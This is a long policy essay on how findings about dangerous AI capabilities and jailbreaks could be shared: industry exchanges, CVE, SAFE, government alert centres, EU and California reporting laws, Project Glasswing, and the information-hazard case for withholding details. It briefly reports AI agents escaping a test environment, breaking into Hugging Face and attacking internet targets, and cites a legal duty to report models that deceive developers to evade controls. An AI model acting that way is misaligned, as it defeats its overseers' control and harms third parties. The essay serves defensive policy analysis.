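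Their last proposal is a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer whose systems might have the flaw. This would help when a flaw affects several AI services, as did each of the two jailbreaks described in the CERT Coordination Center's public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025). Someone who found one of those jailbreaks on a single chatbot would naturally report it to the company that made the chatbot. That company could fix its own product and close the case, leaving its rivals' customers exposed.

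To test every other model, the finder would need permission from each company, as well as time and money. A centre could do the work once and include developers abroad or outside the Forum. It could also set a single date for publication, so that the first company to finish its repair didn't expose the others by announcing it.

Aviation offers some support for collecting reports from many sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

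### The open channels so far

The main public list of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). It gives each flaw a number, so that a bank in Singapore and a software company in Texas know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and approved companies can assign numbers themselves (MITRE, 2024). The list has operated for years and is under strain. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's July forum on the growing number of flaws that AI tools find (CVE Program, 2026).

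CVE suits flaws in AI models poorly. To get a CVE number, a flaw must compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that it exposes secrets, corrupts data or disrupts the service. A chatbot that explains how to make a toxic gas may do none of these things. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its CVE policy and directs people to other channels. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, which is a second obstacle for jailbreaks of models it hosts.

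NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most model flaws should not get CVE numbers. A number should help people find and repair one fault in one product, but most attacks on models exploit something that all such models do. NVIDIA places the fault in the application that allows unlimited questions or fails to catch malicious ones. Its one possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because the damage is then in an identifiable file. The CVE Board (2025) heard a similar view from its AI working group, which was drafting guidance on when flaws in AI products should get numbers.

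This keeps the list tidy, but it doesn't help a hospital look up a flaw in Heron. By NVIDIA's reasoning, a jailbreak that works on many models is a particularly poor candidate for a number, yet that is the kind of flaw the most people need to hear about. A public body can publish a numbered warning about such a flaw by another route, as the CERT Coordination Center did with its notice.

MITRE also runs AI Incident Sharing, whose website opened in September 2024, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). It accepts reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use, so its scope is broader than CVE's. Anyone may submit a report, but only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised results. MITRE considers organisations for membership after they submit a report, so a hospital with no incidents to report may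 not receive the results.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, is open to the public. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists more than 45 new techniques and 20 new case studies. The contributors included Siemens, Fujitsu and National Australia Bank, so this knowledge already crosses borders. One of MITRE's aims for 2025 was to share incidents faster, but Cunningham and Dotter don't report how many were shared. Several independent databases also publish AI incidents. Wei and Heim found that these databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the information others would need to learn from a failure.

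Attacks by AI agents during tests prompted a newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Agents are AI systems that can take actions on other computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that three of its models had attacked targets on the internet. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed between the two announcements and published a draft of SAFE on 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

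SAFE's members would report any AI system that enters someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a rule requiring companies to report an incident even if they believed the environment was simulated. In Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says near misses would be the most valuable reports because companies never publish them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests SAFE could publish tests and detection rules, which would help defenders who never join.

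SAFE was still a proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a request for comments. By then the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, had taken over the alliance from Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when the draft appeared, so the exchange would have no power over the two companies whose agents prompted it. The draft also has no formal safe harbour for companies that report their own failures. Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but no company has yet sent SAFE an embarrassing report.

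### Releasing an alert in stages

The main objection to publication is that it helps attackers. Mirai is a program that hijacks poorly secured internet devices. After its source code became public, other people made their own versions, and SecurityWeek noted that new ones were still appearing in 2019. Researchers writing for LSE found that attacks start sooner after full disclosure but also end sooner.

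Advocates respond by proposing coordinated disclosure in stages. Developers whose systems may have the flaw would get the full method, deployers would get the affected versions and the signs to look for, and the public would be notified last. A deadline for the public notice would preserve some of the pressure that full disclosure put on vendors, because a company could not keep the flaw private indefinitely.

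SAFE's draft follows this pattern. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and tell customers about a credible data exposure within 72 hours. A confidential report to SAFE would follow within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

AI companies already accept similar rules when they find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI prefers private reports and avoids public trackers by default. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires AI companies to notify suppliers first. If a supplier can't assign its own CVE numbers, the AI company may assign one and publish the record after 72 hours, as long as no other authority has done so.

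Deadlines work best for flaws that somebody can repair. Retraining a model may take much longer than 72 hours. If testers found a way to get biological weapon instructions out of an open-weight model, the method would still be unsafe to publish after 90 days, because unrepaired copies of the model would remain. Advocates of wide sharing could instead announce that the model can produce such instructions, without revealing the method, so that health agencies and the companies that sell biological materials could prepare.

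## The case for a government-run alert centre

A warning that an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon does little good unless it reaches and convinces the health agencies and DNA suppliers that could prepare. Supporters of a government-run centre think a public body is best placed to deliver such warnings.

Governments have information that companies lack. Larkfield might see twenty accounts asking Heron about nerve agents without knowing that a spy agency is watching two of the users. The agency might never see what those two people ask a chatbot. Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that companies need the government's intelligence to design safeguards against real threats.

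A government can also require companies to report. Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide what to tell one another, so a company with an embarrassing finding can withhold it.

Public agencies already deal with hospitals, power companies and allied states. In a November letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), US senators asked the government to get AI-powered defences to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses. They wrote that individual companies can't solve a problem that "spans the entire digital economy".

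Only a state can compel reports or release what its spies have learned, and the case for a public centre rests mostly on those two powers. Private bodies can do some of the centre's other work. An ISAC can warn hospitals, and the Forum could open channels abroad.

### From a finding to the people who can act

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a detailed design for such a centre after interviewing 66 experts. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the way security teams handle software flaws. The system would cover AI abilities that pose a serious risk to the public, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or escaping human control. Many of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they could also help defenders.

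A finder, who might be a company's own tester, a contractor, an outside researcher, a government tester or a whistleblower, would send a report to a coordinator, preferably a new office inside the US government. The coordinator would check how serious the report was and send it to defenders, including government agencies, AI companies, and firms such as DNA suppliers. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the reported capability becomes public.

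Each kind of danger would have a standing group of defenders with a lead agency. The health department would lead on biological weapons, the cybersecurity agency CISA on hacking, and the nuclear security agency on nuclear weapons. No existing agency is responsible for AI systems that act on their own, so the coordinator would lead on those itself. If a capability threatened hundreds of lives, the president and the National Security Council would hear about it too.

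O'Brien and colleagues work through an invented case in which academics test a biological design tool before its release. The academics find that it can design working viruses that look unlike any known pathogen. DNA suppliers mostly screen orders by comparing them with a list of dangerous sequences, so they might sell the parts for such a virus without recognising the danger. The company has to report the finding to the coordinator, and if it doesn't, the academics can report it themselves. The health department's group has a military laboratory confirm the result, asks the company to restrict access, and works with suppliers on better screening. A channel between AI companies would probably not have reached the suppliers, who may never have used the tool.

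In a second case, a company discovers during training that its model has become very good at breaking into critical infrastructure. Federal agencies use the model to find and repair flaws, and when an adversary builds a similar model a year later, attacks using it have little effect. The ending is an assumption, but the start resembles what happened in 2026, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability and gave selected defenders controlled access. Anthropic did this without a coordinator, but it also decided who counted as a defender.

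A report would name the developer and the model, list the tests for dangerous capabilities with their results, and describe planned safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which thieves could use to build a competing system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving governments these omitted details as well, so that officials could make better rules. Other developers would receive only information about risks and safeguards, and only if they contributed their own. For alerts, the narrower list seems better, because a hospital or DNA supplier gains nothing from knowing how a model was trained, and the centre can't leak details it never received.

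The office would be small, with 15 staff and a budget that O'Brien and colleagues put at about $8 million a year. They expect it to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, at $8,000 to $80,000 each. At 1,000 reports a year, each employee would average more than one a week, some of them about weapons. The budget covers sorting reports and passing them on, so the agencies that run laboratory tests would need separate funding.

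IAPS has had trouble deciding where to put the office. In the 2024 design, it listed four candidates and said none was an obvious choice. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a later memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. IAPS's *After Mythos* then proposed the Office of the Director of National Intelligence instead. The choice matters because a company may speak more freely to a standards agency than to one that can stop its exports.

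The 2024 design is for the United States only. It leaves open how the coordinator should exchange reports with other countries and how to handle differences between their privacy and intellectual property laws.

### Hersman's classified centre

Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, mainly so that companies and the government can exchange secret information. Companies would send suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but withhold trade secrets and logs that identify users. Government analysts would combine these reports with classified intelligence and tell companies what to look for.

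The IAPS coordinator mainly passes reports to others, while Hersman's centre would also study threats and test models itself. It would start with biological risks. Hersman argues that cyberattacks are common and organisations already have ways to warn each other about them, but AI companies and government have almost nothing comparable for biology. The centre would follow the example of the US National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts from different spy agencies under written rules about Americans' privacy. Companies would help govern the centre, which might encourage them to take part.

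Secrecy would make it hard for the centre to warn many people. Only staff with security clearance could see the most sensitive material, and Hersman expects them to be few and all US citizens. AI companies employ many foreigners, so the engineer best able to fix a model might not be allowed to know why it needs fixing. Hersman proposes writing a second, less secret version of each warning for wider use. For example, the centre could tell a company to block certain requests without revealing which informant had reported them.

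The same method could serve allies. Hersman thinks a jointly run international centre would take too long to negotiate and prefers links between national bodies. These links might later include the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Export controls are an obstacle even among these countries, because a description of how a model helps with a weapon may be controlled information.

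### What the United States has so far

The US government has announced three bodies that cover parts of this work.

| Body | Intended scope | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Threats to the security of AI, across essential industries | The White House ordered it in July 2025; in February 2026 it had no launch date |
| Gold Eagle | Flaws that AI tools find in software | It began taking reports by July 2026 but can't order repairs |
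| Super Intelligence Force | The government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society | President Trump announced it in October 2026; it is a task force rather than a working alert channel |

The AI-ISAC would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It could carry warnings about flaws in AI models as well as phishing and malicious software. But Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that seven months after the White House ordered the centre, CISA's Nick Andersen described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no timetable. Officials were still discussing how to avoid duplicating the work of private groups.

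Gold Eagle is further along. An executive order in June 2026 required the Treasury to form it with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director, and to make participation voluntary, as Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* explains. Government and industry engineers rank flaws and work on repairs. A flaw that an AI tool finds in a hospital's database clearly belongs in Gold Eagle, but it's less clear whether a jailbreak in Heron, or a discovery that Heron can help design a virus, does.

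It is too early to say whether Gold Eagle works. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) promised patching at a speed and scale "never seen before" but didn't say how many flaws anyone had fixed. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute details of flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* called Gold Eagle's promises overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

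That would be useful, but somebody still has to fix the flaws. CISA lists more than 1,600 that attackers are known to use, and audits keep finding federal agencies that have missed the deadlines for fixing them. In CPO Magazine, a security specialist named Krell warned that "coordination does not create the engineers" and suggested paying for repairs as well.

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, is meant to coordinate the government's contacts with outsiders. CISA has the closest ties to many of them, but it was "nowhere to be seen" in the announcement, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts warned that work with infrastructure operators could suffer, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller,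 2026). CISA may have been involved privately. In mid-November, the task force discussed getting critical industries to report attacks that use AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Days later, the senators asked the task force to bring CISA in.

Testers who found that Heron could help with a pathogen could tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with developers on a voluntary basis. A 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to report some safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States therefore has parts of an alert system but no central body that must be told about a dangerous capability.

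### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Laws in the European Union and California require some reports. They differ in what triggers a report and in what the authorities may do with it.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
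| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |

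Under the AI Act, a serious incident leads to harm such as a death, major damage to property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days to report such disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would usually not count as a serious incident. But companies that follow the code send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, so the office may learn of a dangerous capability from that.

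The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. They apply to products with digital parts, including software, and to remote services a product needs to work. A manufacturer must report once it has reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw. If a gang broke into hospitals through Heron's app, Larkfield would have to send a warning within a day. It's less clear whether the rule applies when someone types a jailbreak into their own account. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notice for an incident.

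SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve actual harm, such as a death caused by a stolen model or by a model that its developer can no longer control. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, even if this causes no harm, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The largest developers also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

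All three laws do more to collect reports of attacks and accidents than to provide the early warning of capabilities that IAPS most wanted. They also limit where reports can be sent. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the national team that receives a report must pass it to teams in other EU countries where the product is available, though it may delay this for security reasons. Both EU laws let authorities exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to the federal government, state agencies, the governor and the legislature, but doesn't mention foreign governments. If Larkfield reported an incident in California that also threatened hospitals in Japan, the simplest legal way to alert Japan would probably be through the US federal government.

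### What allied governments share

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of public AI institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. As its new name suggests, members test models together, compare their methods and check how results change between languages. This work could help Japan and Kenya agree on whether a report about Heron is serious, but the network is not an emergency channel for sending such reports.

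Individual institutes do send real alerts. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American centre had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which acts online on a user's behalf. Combined with a known method, these could have let an attacker take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse, an alert that crossed a border. These alerts went to the one company that could fix the problems and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, came from testing it had arranged with both institutes. A developer that refuses such testing wouldn't get the same help.

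The Five Eyes cyber agencies have more practice at warning the public. In May 2023 they jointly described how Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, were hiding inside critical infrastructure by using tools already on the victims' computers. The notice listed commands and file fingerprints to search for, so a power company in New Zealand could check its own network. It shows that allies can agree on a detailed alert and publish it together. But it concerned ordinary hacking and exposed an opponent's methods, which is easier than revealing a weakness in an ally's most valuable AI product.

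Much of what allies have published together about AI is general advice. Several of the agencies issued guidance in 2024 on running AI systems securely and in 2025 on protecting AI data. Such guidance helps a hospital run Heron more safely, but the hospital can't learn from it that someone is currently attacking Heron.

The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* suggests three circles of cooperation: close defence partners, countries that produce AI, and a wider group worried about the risks. A government could then send full details of a dangerous method to a few allies and a warning without those details to many more countries. This is still a proposal, and most of the world's hospitals would be in outer-circle countries, which would receive only the warning. Rival states would need some other arrangement, such as a direct channel between the United States and China.

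### Theft, hacking and fear of regulators

A centre that collects unrepaired flaws gives thieves one place to find them all. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that financial regulators faced questions from Congress in December 2026 after a breach of a Treasury system. Gold Eagle is housed in the Treasury. Whether or not the breach affected Gold Eagle, it showed that attackers can get into the department's systems.

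O'Brien and colleagues propose collecting only what the coordinator needs to sort reports, which would reduce the damage from a theft. A centre could go further and record only that Heron has a serious jailbreak, leaving the jailbreak itself with Larkfield. But whoever confirms the finding needs more than that. In the IAPS biology case, a military laboratory has to be given enough detail to reproduce the danger. Keeping that detail in the laboratory and out of the central database would at least stop one break-in from exposing everything.

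The government may want to use the flaws. The United States has a formal process that allows intelligence officials to keep a flaw secret as a potential weapon. The NSA used a Windows flaw for years before someone stole the agency's exploit and published it in 2017. Attackers then built that exploit into WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. China requires companies to report flaws to the state, which raises the same worry.

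Bradbury reports in *CISA launches security bug reporting program* that CISA has promised not to send the intelligence process any flaws it collects under one programme, which covers federal agencies' own systems. A similar promise would matter more for Gold Eagle because the NSA helped set it up. Hersman would keep the fusion centre separate from foreign spying and domestic policing, but would also bring in experts from the NSA and the CIA. A French developer might reasonably worry that those experts would use a flaw they had learned about at the centre when they returned to their old jobs. Written rules and outside inspection would help, but many foreign companies would find a centre in their own country easier to trust.

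Companies also fear that an honest report will become evidence against them. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer said that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained what confidentiality protections would apply (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The 2015 law that protects some kinds of sharing was due to expire in December. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 gave AI companies another reason to worry, because IAPS once proposed a bureau of that department as the coordinator.

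Hersman would bar the government from using shared information to punish a company, and would give companies that report in good faith protection from legal claims. O'Brien and colleagues would exempt trade secrets in the reports from freedom of information requests. These protections should make companies more willing to report, but no government could promise to do nothing after learning that a model on sale helps people make a virus. A government could promise not to fine Larkfield for anything revealed in its report, while keeping the power to restrict Heron until Larkfield had fixed it. For a company that earns most of its money from one model, that restriction might be a greater threat than a fine.

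## The case for withholding details

Alerts shared through a club of AI companies, a public list or a government centre could each reveal a harmful method to people who have no part in fixing the flaw. Supporters of withholding would tell those people later, only in outline, or not at all. They argue that telling too few people is easier to correct than telling too many, because a sender can always warn more people about a jailbreak but can't make anyone forget how it works.

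Mistakes in disclosure last longest when the danger has no quick fix. Larkfield might retrain Heron in weeks, but a recipe for a virus stays useful to an attacker until someone develops a defence. Information can also become more dangerous after publication, when no one can withdraw it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) pointed out that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the Spanish flu were already public while machines for making DNA were getting better and easier to obtain.

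### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the specifics. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent possibility, even one that is already public.

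Removing the exact input from a jailbreak alert deals with the data hazard, but the other two may remain. In Bostrom's example, once one country had shown that a nuclear bomb would work, others knew that an attempt to copy it could succeed.

Suppose an attacker has twenty ideas for misusing AI models, each idea takes a month to test, and only one works. The attacker would need ten and a half months on average to find it by testing the ideas in random order. An attacker willing to spend only three months would have a 15% chance of success. If an alert contains just enough detail to identify the right idea, both attackers can succeed in a month. The alert helps attackers less if they already thought that idea was the most promising.

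Bostrom argues that the more accurately defenders identify their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. But clumsy secrecy attracts attention. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's rather dull memoir, the book became a bestseller. A heavily redacted alert might likewise interest attackers more than no alert would.

Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to dangerous information is to ignore the hazard, because the benefits of sharing are so much larger than the risks.

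### Why the most optimistic person decides

When several organisations have the same harmful method, any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publication even if everyone wants what is best for the world. Each organisation has to estimate whether publishing would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic, and the method is released if even one of them acts on its estimate. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

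Suppose publishing a jailbreak would do more harm than good, and each company that has it has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly publishing it. With six companies, the chance that none publishes is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so the chance that at least one does is about 47%. With eighteen companies, it rises to about 85%. In general, if each of *N* holders has probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

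The formula assumes that the companies judge independently. They could compare their reasoning before deciding whether to reveal a jailbreak, but they may have to reveal it to one another to do so. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that each holder should be more cautious than its own estimate would justify. In one version of their model, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people could act, each should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least about half the typical error in their estimates. If four could act, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as the typical error.

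The curse also works in reverse when sharing a warning requires unanimous consent. If any of six companies can veto a warning, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a useful one, they will block 47% of useful warnings. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. A company could use the same argument to justify hiding an embarrassing flaw.

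### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried warning selected defenders first. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company decided not to release the model to the public and instead gave defenders access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

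The first eleven outside partners were large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations, including providers of power, water and healthcare, from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not list them. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

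Anthropic withheld both the model and the details of the flaws. It reported the flaws to the people who maintained the software. For many unrepaired flaws, it also published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it. Anthropic's policy is to disclose a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner.

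In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Fixing them took longer, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
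| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches before the 90 days were up. Some partners with their own engineers moved faster. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

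A hospital outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview to scan its own systems, but it could install patches from Microsoft or Mozilla and follow Anthropic's general advice to update faster, require more than a password at login and keep detailed logs. It could also look for flaws with weaker public models. Anthropic's business customers used one such model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, in three weeks.

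Two months later, the public got a similar model, Claude Fable 5, which used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but had stronger safeguards against misuse. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualified.

### How large the danger was

Some security specialists thought the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond the evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by mid-May, outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits.

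The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. Mythos Preview was also well ahead of the standard GPT-5.5. Epoch thought some people had missed this difference because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

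The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and the same spending on older models might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

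Epoch concluded that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would need to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Restricting the model therefore probably did more to keep attackers from getting exploits than to keep them from learning where the flaws were.

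### Keeping capabilities from rival states

When a government warns another country that an AI model can break into power stations, it also reveals how capable its own country's models are. Bostrom calls the risk of strengthening an opponent in this way an *enemy hazard*. A rival may learn how far behind it is and which abilities to work on. It may then work harder to build its own model, even without receiving the one described.

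Something like this seems to have happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited access to a small group but publicly described what the model could do. Its abilities worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The companies might well have done so anyway, since American models were improving quickly. Complete silence would have hidden the idea for longer, but Anthropic could hardly have recruited 200 organisations without telling them why.

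The US government went further with its June export order over the jailbreak Amazon had found. The order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and it barred all foreigners from using them, whether in the US or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though officials had described a jailbreak to the company. Anthropic was the one organisation that certainly needed those details, because it had to fix the problem.

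Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 therefore did little to keep that exploit from them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 four days earlier, while foreign partners were still waiting.

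On 16 October, China proposed its own restrictions, which would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports. Chinese officials said they wanted to prevent the loss of control over technologies and their "improper proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The list includes large models, AI agents and computing clusters. China would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding vulnerabilities, both of which matter for alerts, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua article by Xie and Huang (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

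As well as covering malicious code, the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive state data and from agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Chinese companies could still offer their models abroad through apps and websites, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public. The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately.

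Under such rules, a Chinese company that found a flaw in foreign software could probably still report it, but might need a licence to explain how its AI had found it. The company could then find it safer to send a short, vague alert, or none.

### Insiders, attackers and time

Withholding a method does little good if attackers can find it themselves. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. The hydrogen bomb was a better-kept secret, and by the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it because they thought secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

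Secrecy also favours insiders. Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that insiders gain status and power from access to secrets. Three of Glasswing's first partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. They could use the model for defence eight weeks before the programme's first large expansion, while smaller competitors had to use public models and foreign hospitals had no say in who got access first.

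Supporters of withholding reply that even temporary secrecy can be worthwhile. Suppose 10,000 hospitals need the same patch, and every two weeks half of those still exposed install it. If the details come out on the first day, attackers can try them on all 10,000. If they come out after six weeks, only 1,250 are still exposed. Even if an attacker discovers the method after four weeks, only 2,500 are exposed.

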